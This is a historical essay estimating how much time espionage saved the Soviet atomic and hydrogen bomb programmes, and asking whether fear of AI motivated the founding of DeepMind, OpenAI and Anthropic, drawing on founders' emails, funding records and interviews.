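That comparison is weaker than it looks because the Americans had pursued the three methods at the same time, so dropping two of them would have saved a lot of money and labour but not necessarily much time. The Soviet Union also didn't drop both. Chernyshev (2025), of the Russian weapons institute at Sarov, describes a government order of June 1947 for a plant to separate uranium with magnets, a method the Americans had largely given up. Knowledge was also scarcer than uranium in the American project, while the Soviet project was desperately short of both.

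The committee was judging how far the whole Soviet programme had advanced by 1951, and what that meant for Soviet ability to fight an atomic war, so its 18 months did not refer to the first test. This explains why it ranked Bruno Pontecorvo, a reactor physicist, as the second most damaging of the four. It had no proof that he had spied before he fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950. If he hadn't, he could have helped only with later bombs, because the first was tested a year before he arrived.

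The committee's list was also incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports the discovery of another spy, Seborer, who had defected in 1951. Another spy may not have saved the Soviets more time, because a second copy of a drawing adds little. The duplicate may still have helped reassure the suspicious Beria.

Other estimates from the time were much higher. The committee quoted William Laurence, a New York Times reporter who had covered the Manhattan Project from the inside. He wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues thought Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union at least a year, but his own estimate was three to ten years. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes Laurence's November 1948 forecast that the Soviet Union would need about four more years to build a bomb. The first Soviet test came a little over three years earlier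 than he predicted. The low end of his estimate is therefore about what he would have got by attributing his entire forecasting error to Fuchs.

Historians have settled on smaller estimates. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so espionage would have saved between 16 and 40 months. The Nuclear Museum says the scholarship suggests a saving of six months to two years.

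Soviet participants agreed that intelligence had helped but disagreed about how much credit it deserved. In 1943 Kurchatov wrote that it had allowed his scientists to bypass many very laborious stages. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* quotes Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb, as saying that the intelligence saved time and helped his team avoid failures. But in *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) reject the claim that the bomb was the work of spies rather than physicists.

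People had strong reasons to exaggerate in both directions. Holloway describes a bitter dispute in Russia in the 1990s between scientists and the intelligence services, with the scientists defending both their reputations and their national pride. Many of the scientists also didn't know what they owed to spies. Kurchatov could not reveal his sources, so he presented stolen results as his own suggestions and became famous for his intuition. Some of his colleagues assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. A physicist could therefore sincerely but wrongly say that the project had solved a problem by itself.

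### Waiting for plutonium

Another way to estimate the time saved is to identify what delayed the bomb. For a plutonium bomb, a reactor has to turn some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. Chemists then have to extract the plutonium from the highly radioactive fuel, and metalworkers have to shape it. Chernyshev gives dates for each step.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Experimental reactor starts | 25 December 1946 |
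| Production reactor starts | June 1948 |
| First irradiated uranium reaches the chemical plant | 22 December 1948 |
| First product reaches the metal plant | February 1949 |
| Metal plant makes the plutonium hemispheres for the bomb | August 1949 |
| Test | 29 August 1949 |

The scientists tested the bomb in the same month that its plutonium parts were made, which suggests that plutonium production limited how soon they could test it. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had only 19 kilograms of plutonium, while American reactors had produced about 950.

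Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that problems with the first plutonium reactor closed it for a year. That is hard to fit into these dates, because the reactor started only 14 months before the test, and in that time it had to irradiate the uranium and the other two plants had to process it. The shutdown was probably shorter, or some of it came after the first bomb. But even a stoppage of a few months would have delayed the test, and a drawing of the American bomb could not have prevented the stoppage.

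The experimental reactor needed about 46 tons of uranium and the production reactor another 150. Soviet mines produced only about 2 tons of uranium concentrate in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945, so filling both reactors at the 1945 rate would have taken more than 25 years. Mining grew very quickly after that, but about 73 per cent of the uranium the Soviet Union had accumulated by 1949 came from Germany and Czechoslovakia.

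The uranium that Khariton found in Germany in 1945 was therefore extremely valuable, but it is hard to say how much time it saved. Holloway got Kurchatov's estimate of a year secondhand, from Khariton, and Chernyshev gives what seems to be the same remark as "several years", so it is unclear which figure is right. Saving a year on the experimental reactor also didn't necessarily save a year on the bomb, because engineers often began building the full-size plants before they had results from the experimental ones. Whatever time the uranium saved was due to the Soviet army and the scientists who searched behind it, not to the spies at Los Alamos.

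Chernyshev concludes from the shortage that deciding before August 1945 to speed up the project would hardly have produced a bomb any sooner. If so, Stalin lost little time by ignoring his scientists' wartime appeals, because most of the uranium was in places his army hadn't yet reached. But an earlier decision could have sent geologists out sooner to look for deposits within the Soviet Union, and they did find usable ones once they looked. Because of the shortage, starting a year earlier would have saved less than a year, but it could still have saved some time.

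If the date of the first Soviet test depended on plutonium, a stolen design could have saved time only if the Soviet Union's own design would have been ready after the plutonium. The government set up Khariton's weapons laboratory in April 1946, more than three years before there was enough plutonium for a bomb. If his team would have needed three years to design a bomb without help, the design Fuchs passed on saved no time. If it would have needed four, the test would have come in April 1950, about eight months later than it did.

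Soviet physicists had a bomb design of their own. Khariton told The Independent that they chose the American one because it had already been tested and they knew it would work. They did this partly to avoid a failed test, which would have used up plutonium they could not quickly replace. Even if the Soviet design had been ready on time, using the American one might have saved months, but only if the Soviet one would have failed.

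Fuchs also told Soviet scientists, before they had any plutonium to measure, that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. These neutrons can set off the chain reaction before the bomb has finished bringing its material together. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, which is too slow a method for plutonium. Designers have to use implosion instead, squeezing the plutonium from all sides with explosives. Without Fuchs, Soviet scientists would probably have discovered this problem only after their experimental reactor started at the end of 1946, which would have left them less than three years to develop implosion. This makes it more likely, though still not certain, that the Soviet bomb would have been delayed without him.

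The arrival of highly enriched uranium would have limited such a delay. Holloway points out that if the Soviet Union had obtained it earlier, its first bomb would have been a gun-type one, which doesn't need implosion. He dates the first highly enriched uranium to 1951. Chernyshev dates uranium of 75 per cent purity to November 1949 and better material to 1950, but agrees that the first bomb to use it was tested in 1951. Even if Khariton's team had never made implosion work, they could probably have tested a uranium bomb in 1951 or soon afterwards, so the stolen design by itself could hardly have saved much more than two years. This assumes that the enrichment plants would have been ready at the same time without spies, which is uncertain because Fuchs had also supplied information about gaseous diffusion.

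Espionage might have saved as much time by influencing which material Kurchatov chose. According to Chernyshev, he decided to concentrate on plutonium in 1943, after learning from intelligence that Fermi's reactor had worked. If he had concentrated on enriched uranium instead, the first Soviet bomb might not have been ready until about 1951. But Smyth's official account, which the American government published in August 1945, described how to make plutonium, although it left out implosion. The Soviet government printed 30,000 copies in Russian the next year. Without the spies, Kurchatov would therefore still have learned that the plutonium route worked just as the crash programme was beginning, before the Soviet Union had built a large plant. The spies told him two years earlier, but for most of that time he had neither the uranium nor the staff to make much use of the information.

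Much of the other intelligence covered reactors, uranium metal, heavy water and the gas used in enrichment. In 1943 Kurchatov singled out 237 documents on producing plutonium and enriched uranium as valuable. Some of this intelligence concerned the steps that were holding up the bomb, so it may have saved more time than the drawing of the bomb. None of the estimates separates the time it saved from the time saved by the rest.

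All this evidence is consistent with espionage having saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It could have saved only a few months, if Khariton's own design would have worked the first time. Ten years is very hard to believe, because it would mean that without espionage the Soviet Union would still have had no bomb in 1959, eight years after it had enough enriched uranium for one.

### What the Americans expected

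American forecasts from before the test might seem to offer a better baseline, because they left out espionage. Gordin explains that the extent of Soviet spying was secret, so no forecaster explicitly allowed for it. Even General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and knew the most about the spying, seems not to have considered it.

| Forecast | First Soviet bomb | Compared with August 1949 |
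|---|---|---|
| Kurchatov's plan, 1945 | 1947 | About two years too early |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | Perhaps two years away | Nearly two years too early |
| Szilard, October 1945 | Perhaps six years away | About two years too late |
| Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years away | 11 to 16 years too late |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | Five years away | About two years too late |
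| Arthur Compton, 1948 | At least four years away, perhaps not before 1970 | Nearly three years too late, or more |
| CIA, 1948 and 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 the earliest | Nearly four years too late |

If these forecasts described a Soviet programme without spies, they imply that espionage saved about two years (Bethe and Seitz), nearly four (the CIA) or more than ten (Groves). Two months earlier, Groves had given the War Department a much shorter forecast of seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace, and less with a major effort. Espionage can't explain the differences between these forecasts, because none of them took it into account.

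The CIA's error had a more obvious cause. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that the agency's analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys suggesting that the Soviet Union had very little usable uranium. They thought this shortage would cancel out any advantage from captured German scientists or spying. Their critical-path argument was sensible, but the Soviet Union had more usable uranium than they thought.

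The analysts also had evidence that they were wrong. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could be producing as much as 60 tons of the metal a month. Known uranium reserves could not support nearly that much, so the analysts discounted the calcium reports and kept their estimate of the reserves. The CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. If the analysts had believed the Bitterfeld reports, they would probably have forecast an earlier date without assuming that espionage had helped any more than they already thought.

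One of the analysts' calculations comes close to the actual date once we correct its starting point. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just reached the stage of Fermi's reactor of December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, so at the same pace the earliest date for a Soviet bomb was January 1950. But the Soviet experimental reactor had started in December 1946. Counting 31 months from then gives July 1949, one month before the actual test.

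American experience was an excellent guide to how long the Soviet Union would take to get from its first reactor to its first bomb, although Steury thinks it was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable overall. Soviet scientists took as long as the Americans over this step, even though they had a working design to copy. This could mean that the design saved little time, or that it saved a lot and made up for poorer uranium and an economy wrecked by the war. We can't tell which from the comparison, but it does make it hard to argue that the Soviet Union must have had help simply because it finished so quickly.

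The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came several years earlier than American forecasters expected. But Kurchatov, who knew far more than they did about the stolen information, had planned a test for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss that date. American surprise is therefore poor evidence of how much time the spies saved.

Many American forecasts said about five years, but Gordin argues that their agreement was mostly only apparent. Forecasters seldom specified whether they meant five years to a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile. They also counted from different dates. Bethe and Seitz meant five years from 1946. The CIA's two dates, mid-1950 and mid-1953, were five years after the first American bombs and five years after the forecast itself, respectively. People who had said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949, by which time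 it meant 1954.

Physicists tended to think the main difficulty in building a Soviet bomb was the science, which Soviet physicists could manage, while Groves thought it was industry and raw materials. Gordin concludes that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet Union down but hadn't allowed for Stalin's ability to force a ruined country to build the factories anyway. The physicists' predictions of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb were more accurate partly because they had underestimated the obstacles Groves worried about.

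The estimates of time saved by spies have the same problem. The congressional committee considered four particular men and the state of the programme in 1951, while Holloway considered all intelligence about the American bomb and the date of the first Soviet one. So although six months to two years, at least 18 months, and a bomb in 1951 or 1952 seem to roughly agree, their agreement doesn't make any of them much more certain.

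### The two hydrogen bomb teams

Soviet secrecy accidentally created something close to a comparison group. Two teams of theorists worked on the hydrogen bomb after Fuchs's description of an American design reached Moscow in 1948. Yakov Zeldovich, who led one team, was allowed to read Fuchs's material, but the other team, which was led by Igor Tamm and included Andrei Sakharov, was not.

Zeldovich's team worked on a design they called the Tube, a Soviet version of the one Fuchs had described. An atomic bomb at one end was meant to ignite a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They kept trying until early 1954, when they concluded it was hopeless. The government had asked Tamm's team only to check Zeldovich's calculations. While checking them, Sakharov thought of his layered design, known as the Layer Cake, and a few months later Vitaly Ginzburg suggested a better fuel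 for it. The Layer Cake exploded with a force of about 400,000 tons of TNT in the 1953 test.

The team that had the stolen design therefore reached a dead end, while the other team produced a bomb. Bethe had predicted something like this in May 1952, when he wrote that American theorists had found every important point of their early programme to be wrong, so anyone who relied on Fuchs's information would fail too. Edward Teller, the main American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, replied that the early ideas might lead to the right one. Holloway thinks the Soviet evidence supports Bethe. But Fuchs had also passed on the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel, which later proved essential. Soviet scientists didn't see its importance at the time, but Holloway counts it among the ideas they had to work with.

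Comparing two teams can't show that espionage slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb down. Nobody chose their members at random, and Sakharov might have thought of the Layer Cake in either team. The teams also had different jobs. Zeldovich had been working on the subject since 1946, and it was probably easier for newcomers to look for an alternative to the Tube. The Americans had reached the same dead end without espionage, and Zeldovich's team might have too.

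The teams were also less separate than they seem. Goncharov shows that two of Zeldovich's colleagues on the "informed" team in Moscow, like Sakharov, had no permission to see the intelligence. Sakharov also learned a good deal from it indirectly. In June 1949 he visited the weapons laboratory and saw the design of the first Soviet atomic bomb, a copy of the American one. This encouraged Tamm's team to redesign the Layer Cake as a sphere that ordinary explosives would compress.

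Tamm's team received some of Fuchs's data. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see measurements of how readily deuterium fuses with tritium. Officials refused to show the documents to "extra" people, but agreed to send the numbers without saying where they came from. By these measurements, the reaction was dozens of times more likely than Ginzburg had assumed, which made his fuel look much better. Tamm received them on 27 April, about a year after Soviet intelligence had obtained them and twelve days after an American journal had published similar ones.

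## Did fear of AI create the laboratories that scaled deep learning?

Governments decided how much to spend on the atomic bomb, but in the early years of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), a few founders and private investors made the comparable decisions. DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) were three of the companies that went on to scale deep learning by training larger models on more data with more computing power. People who feared advanced AI helped start or fund all three. Their fear clearly influenced the decision to start OpenAI and probably the decision to start Anthropic. At DeepMind, the influence of fear is harder to separate from the founders' wish to build AGI.

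### The accusation

In 2023 Sam Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. His claim is strongest as evidence about the founding of OpenAI, because he helped to found it. But he was writing in public more than seven years later, about a man who thought companies like his might kill everyone, and he may have been teasing. Yudkowsky's name doesn't appear in the emails that have since come out about OpenAI's founding. That is only weak evidence against Altman's account, because Yudkowsky's arguments could have reached him through others. Altman and his co-founder Elon Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of machines much cleverer than people.

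Interest in AGI is also different from fear of it. Yudkowsky argued that AGI was possible and that it would be extremely dangerous, and a listener could accept the first claim and dismiss the second. Some of the influence Altman described may have come from the first claim, which people with no interest in AGI's dangers were also making. The MAUD report raises the same difficulty because it gave American officials both a technical finding and a reason for alarm.

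Scott Alexander's argument that safety advocates started the leading AI companies rests on several people. He pointed to two at DeepMind: Shane Legg, a co-founder who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, who had talked about pausing as AI neared superintelligence so that the world's best mathematicians could study the system. Alexander guessed that they had hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful company, which could take its time checking its work because no rival was close behind. He noted that OpenAI's founders can't have had the same reason, because a second company was likely to start a race with DeepMind, and admitted that he still hadn't worked out what they were thinking. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to start a company that they presented as more careful still. Alexander concluded that people worried about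 AI not only failed to oppose the AI companies but kept creating them and leading investment in them.

Alexander was writing in 2022, before the OpenAI emails came out, and relied mostly on founders' public statements. Founders who only wanted money and recruits would also have had good reason to say the same things. Private papers, evidence from before a company existed, and signs that someone gave something up are more useful.

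### DeepMind: concern and ambition together

Legg was thinking about dangerous AI well before DeepMind existed. He won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the problem. On 31 October 2009 he spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, and his last slide described what he called the "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, thought that slide deserved the most attention.

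But Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute about what to do. In a blog post from the same year, he described its plan as a single, centrally coordinated attempt to build a provably correct system, and thought betting on one such project would almost certainly fail. He preferred something like a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop the ones that got nowhere and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When a team began to make serious progress, the priority would become making its design as safe as possible.

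The post is good evidence of Legg's motives because he wrote it before he had a company to promote. It shows that he cared about safety and already wanted people to build AGI. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", but that abstract work on safety would be very shaky without a more concrete understanding of AGI. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent. Somebody with those beliefs might start a company so that careful people would build AGI first, or simply because AGI seemed achievable and exciting. His writings fit both explanations, and he may not have distinguished between them.

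DeepMind's first outside money came through people who worried about AI, but that doesn't mean their worry was the reason for it. *Book Review*, a newsletter's account of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes how the founders Hassabis and Legg went to the United States to look for seed capital. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. The founders were already raising money, so the introduction can't have caused their decision to start the company, though it could have caused the investment.

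Thiel's own motive doesn't look much like fear. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the biography and a documentary, reports that he paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind and suggests that he liked investments nobody else believed in. The article describes its findings as mostly gossip. *Book review*, a different reader's notes on the same biography, gives a similar explanation and adds that by late 2012 Thiel had declined to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. If he had been frightened of AGI, he would have had more reason to stay involved as other people began to take it seriously, although the price may have been enough to put him off.

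Musk is a better example of someone who invested because of the danger. He met Hassabis through Thiel and put in $5 million. Huxiu describes his main concern as safety, since he thought such an important tool should be in responsible hands, but also partly credits Hassabis's salesmanship. Hassabis had presented DeepMind as a new Manhattan Project, with himself as Oppenheimer. In 2013 the company raised another $25 million, including $13.6 million from Solina Chau, who represented the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. Chau's investment was almost twice Thiel's and Musk's combined, and it has no obvious connection with fear of AI.

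Without Yudkowsky's introduction, Hassabis and Legg might have reached Thiel anyway, because he sponsored the summit they were attending. Without any discussion of AI risk, the summit itself might not have happened, because the Singularity Institute organised it, and very few other investors in 2010 would have listened to a plan to build AGI. But Hassabis could perhaps have paid for a small start himself, because, according to Huxiu, he had made several million pounds from an earlier games company.

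Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $500 million and $650 million, depending on the report. According to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, Google agreed as part of the deal to create a safety and ethics review board. The founders presumably used some of their bargaining power to get this, which makes it better evidence of their concern than an interview. But we don't know whether they would have turned Google down without the board, since Hassabis was tired of raising money and Google had the computers he needed.

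Legg told TIME that he would also often talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what dangers it could pose, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said these conversations had made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job. Her account shows that a new employee heard the warning, but not that the warning led her to join, since she may have joined in spite of it.

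### OpenAI: the emails

In his 2011 interview, Legg called greater awareness of AI risk a possible "double edged sword". He worried that by the time mainstream researchers took an interest, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Four years later, Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared what DeepMind, which Musk had helped to fund, might do under Google.

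We know a good deal about the founders' reasons because Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. The court case and OpenAI's public replies made public many of the founders' private messages, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects. Most of the important ones mention both some worry about AI and another motive.

| Date | Writer | Worry about AI | Other motive |
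|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman | Wonders whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI | Wants "someone other than Google to do it first" |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman | Safety should be a "first-class requirement" | To create the first general AI |
| 8 December 2015 | Musk | The power of AI could become too concentrated | The announcement is meant to attract top talent |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind has a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" | OpenAI needs the best people in order to compete |
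| 20 September 2017 | Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman | Somebody could create an "AGI dictatorship" | They admit that hopes of a financial return influenced them |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman | "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" | The moral high ground is "our biggest tool" |

Concern about AI preceded the decision to found the laboratory. Altman's email of May 2015 is the earliest known proposal for it. He began by considering whether AI could be stopped, and thought it almost definitely could not. He then suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran at the time, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

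Altman wrote this privately, nearly seven months before OpenAI's launch, so it can't have been publicity. It could still have been a sales pitch, because he wanted help from Musk, a billionaire who was afraid of AI. An entrepreneur with no such fears might have opened the same way. Altman's later proposals are a little harder to explain as a pitch. In November he suggested bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted researchers' contracts to mention the rule. A founder who cared only about speed would have had little reason to put such a restriction in writing, unless he thought Musk would insist on it.

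The two men had also been planning a public letter in favour of regulating AI. In June 2015 Altman advised waiting until the laboratory had got going, and then releasing the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed. He seems to have been willing to accept rules binding his own laboratory, but he wanted to start it first.

### Rivalry with Google

Fortune (2023) explains OpenAI's founding as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind and to the fear that Google's lead would become a monopoly. The emails support this. Altman mentioned Google in his first message, and in February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Nearly three years later he was still writing that humanity's future was in the hands of "Demis". OpenAI's published version blacks out the name, but The Tech Emails Files, an index of trial exhibits, includes it.

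But the rivalry itself came partly from fear of AI. Musk feared that DeepMind would win because he expected AGI to give whoever controlled it enormous power. A Google lead in online maps would hardly have worried him. American officials in 1942 had similarly mixed reasons for hurrying, since they feared the atomic bomb mainly because Germany might get it first.

The founders wrote about concentrated power much more often than about extinction. Musk told a journalist in 2016, through an assistant, that they had created OpenAI to make sure no one company or person controlled AI. Brockman's remark about everyone dying is an exception, and he made it two years after the launch. Altman paid tribute to Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky's main warning was that nobody would be able to control AGI at all. If that warning had persuaded Musk and Altman, they would have had little reason to think a second laboratory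 would help. They seem to have accepted that AGI would be immensely powerful and worried mostly about who would own it.

### Safety as a recruiting tool

A more cynical explanation is that talk of safety and the good of humanity helped OpenAI hire people, and it did help. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new staff. He told Musk that the staff were happy to hear the offers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

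OpenAI's founders gave different reasons in private and in public for sharing their research. In January 2016 a critic warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could increase the danger, because someone unscrupulous might use it. Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Two months later a fact checker from the magazine Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that doing so was best for the world in the short term, and he didn't mention recruitment.

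That exchange is good evidence that the founders used openness to attract staff. It doesn't show that they were pretending to be worried about AI, because Sutskever took the critic's scenario seriously in the same private message and gave it as a reason for keeping secrets later.

Altman's memories of recruiting have little to do with fear. He told Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025) that "The pitch was just come build AGI". He thought it worked because the goal was so heretical that it interested only original thinkers. Fortune (2025) reports that he recalled that AGI was then a career-threatening subject, and that he "stalked" Sutskever to recruit him. If he is right, many of the researchers joined because they wanted to build AGI and had found almost nowhere else that would admit to trying. Fear might then have mattered more to the people who set up and funded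 OpenAI than to the researchers they recruited. But his account of what attracted researchers doesn't explain why he wrote to Musk.

### What the founders gave up

Some of OpenAI's early staff gave up much higher pay to join. The founding team each received $275,000 a year and some Y Combinator stock, while Brockman noted that Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. Others gave up much less. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000, although he thought he could easily have got $300,000. Accepting lower pay shows that a researcher cared about something besides money, but that might have been the chance to work with Sutskever or to build AGI first, rather than fear of AI.

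The negotiations of 2017 are a better test. The founders had decided they might need a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it at the start. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that this arrangement could make Musk the kind of dictator they were trying to prevent. They knew they might lose him over it. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

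Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their best-known backer over who would control AGI, in a private message that nobody expected a court to publish. This is strong evidence that their fear of concentrated power was sincere. It isn't perfect, since they were also negotiating over their own shares and authority, and admitted that they hadn't raised the problem earlier because they thought their equity was good enough.

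Musk gave OpenAI money without receiving shares. In November 2015 he told Brockman to announce $1 billion in commitments and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't, but he gave far less. According to OpenAI's figures, it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others during its time as a non-profit, so he supplied under a third of the donations (Fortune, 2024). At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had given $38 million (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). The jury rejected the suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case concerned what OpenAI did with its non-profit mission, so the verdict is little evidence of why the founders started it.

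The released emails are also a biased and incomplete record. Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each had reasons to choose messages that helped their side, and the founders must have settled many things in person. The archive contains plenty of messages that make the founders look noble and plenty that make them look ambitious or calculating. The unflattering ones are more convincing, because both sides wanted to show that they had been loyal to the original mission.

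### Anthropic: leaving a company that was already scaling

Anthropic's founders were already working towards AGI at OpenAI, so a wish to build it doesn't explain very well why they started another company. Dario Amodei had helped lead the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had become a vice-president of research. He and several colleagues left after a dispute with OpenAI's executives and started Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Its president, Amodei's sister Daniela, said they were concentrating on the culture and governance needed to develop safe AI systems "as we scale".

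Amodei was concerned about safety before the dispute. In 2017 one of his teams began training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. He wanted to try the method on language models, and in 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he needed one "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Early models were too weak for this, so his safety research gave him a reason to train larger ones.

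Amodei also argued that because models like GPT-2 might be dangerous, as OpenAI had warned, OpenAI should scale them up as fast as possible but not release them immediately. This would give it time to make them safe before its competitors caught up. In this case fear of AI directly influenced a decision to scale deep learning, as well as a decision to start a company.

Amodei's colleagues supported the same plan for different reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief that larger models would keep improving, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman pushed for the most ambitious option. Any of these reasons alone might have been enough to get a larger model approved. But some researchers at OpenAI preferred to scale more gradually, so without Amodei's argument the company might have taken smaller steps.

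Anthropic's founders left senior jobs at OpenAI, for which Microsoft had just built one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. If they had only wanted to train the largest possible models, they would have done better to stay, at least for a while. But they may also have wanted to run their own company, and anyone who leaves after a quarrel with management has an incentive to describe it as one of principle. Nearly all of the Musk emails date from before the split, so we have to rely much more on the founders' public explanations than we do for OpenAI.

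The evidence about Anthropic's early funding is stronger. The company had raised $580 million by the time Alexander wrote his essay, and he reported that most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed its promises about safety. Many members of these two overlapping movements regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. If Alexander was right, people who feared AI provided at least $290 million, more than twice what OpenAI raised from all its donors as a non-profit. Prominent members of the same movements also encouraged engineers to apply for jobs at Anthropic.

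### New resources or borrowed ones?

Fear of AI brought some money into the field that would probably have gone elsewhere. Effective altruists who gave to prevent catastrophes had no particular reason to invest in software companies, and Musk would hardly have donated $38 million to an ordinary university laboratory. In 2017 Holden Karnofsky, who ran a foundation that funded research on AI risk, was apparently ready to offer OpenAI more money if it remained a non-profit.

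Most of the best researchers, by contrast, already worked on deep learning. OpenAI hired Sutskever from Google and in February 2016 was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, another leading researcher there. Such hires moved research time from Google to OpenAI rather than adding to it. They might still have sped up the field if the researchers worked on something more important at OpenAI, or if the competition for staff raised salaries and persuaded more students to take up the subject. The day after its launch, OpenAI gave each member of its founding team an extra $100,000 a year to help them resist other offers.

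The donations OpenAI received were also small compared with what Google was spending. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, estimated in 2018 that DeepMind alone had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, not including computing. OpenAI raised roughly $135 million in all its years as a non-profit. Some of its support in those years was commercial. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million and help promoting Microsoft's products. Musk and Altman disliked the promotional terms, and Microsoft agreed to drop them.

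The founders soon found that donors could not fund their plans. Brockman reported in January 2018 that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. The next year OpenAI created a company that could offer investors a limited profit, and Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla led its first investment round. Altman was already discussing a further investment of several billion dollars. Fear of AI had helped fund a laboratory that could attract such sums, but the money came largely from people who hoped for a return.

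OpenAI spent its early years mainly on projects other than the large language models that later made it famous. In 2017 Sutskever's updates to Musk were mostly about the video game Dota 2, a robot hand learning to solve a Rubik's Cube, and AI systems that improved by competing against each other, which he considered a key path to AGI. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that work on language was going well and that he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot the following year. OpenAI was three years old by then. Even if its founders would have waited until 2018 to start it had they not feared Google and AGI, large language models would not necessarily have arrived three years later.

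## What else was pushing deep learning towards larger models?

Most of the methods behind OpenAI's large language models came from elsewhere. By 2012 university researchers had learned to train large neural networks on graphics processors, and in 2017 a team at Google published the design that most large language models now use. These researchers and their employers had reasons for building larger models that had nothing to do with fear of AI. The stronger those reasons were, the more of the growth in model size would have happened without warnings.

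### Graphics processors, photographs and AlexNet

A neural network is a program containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running the network on examples, measuring its errors, changing the parameters slightly to reduce those errors, and repeating this a huge number of times. A network with more parameters can learn subtler patterns, but usually needs more examples and much more arithmetic.

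Graphics processors, or GPUs, made the arithmetic of training affordable. Chip makers designed them for tasks such as video games, where a chip has to do the same simple calculation for many points on the screen at once. Training a network also involves vast numbers of simple calculations, most of which can be done at the same time. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for other purposes. Many people were sceptical, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of training on GPUs back to at least 2005, and by 2009 one group had used them for a network with 100 million parameters.

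The examples came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that appeared in 2009 and received little attention at first. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. AlexNet did far better than traditional methods. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* credits it with bringing deep networks, big datasets and GPUs together for the first time.

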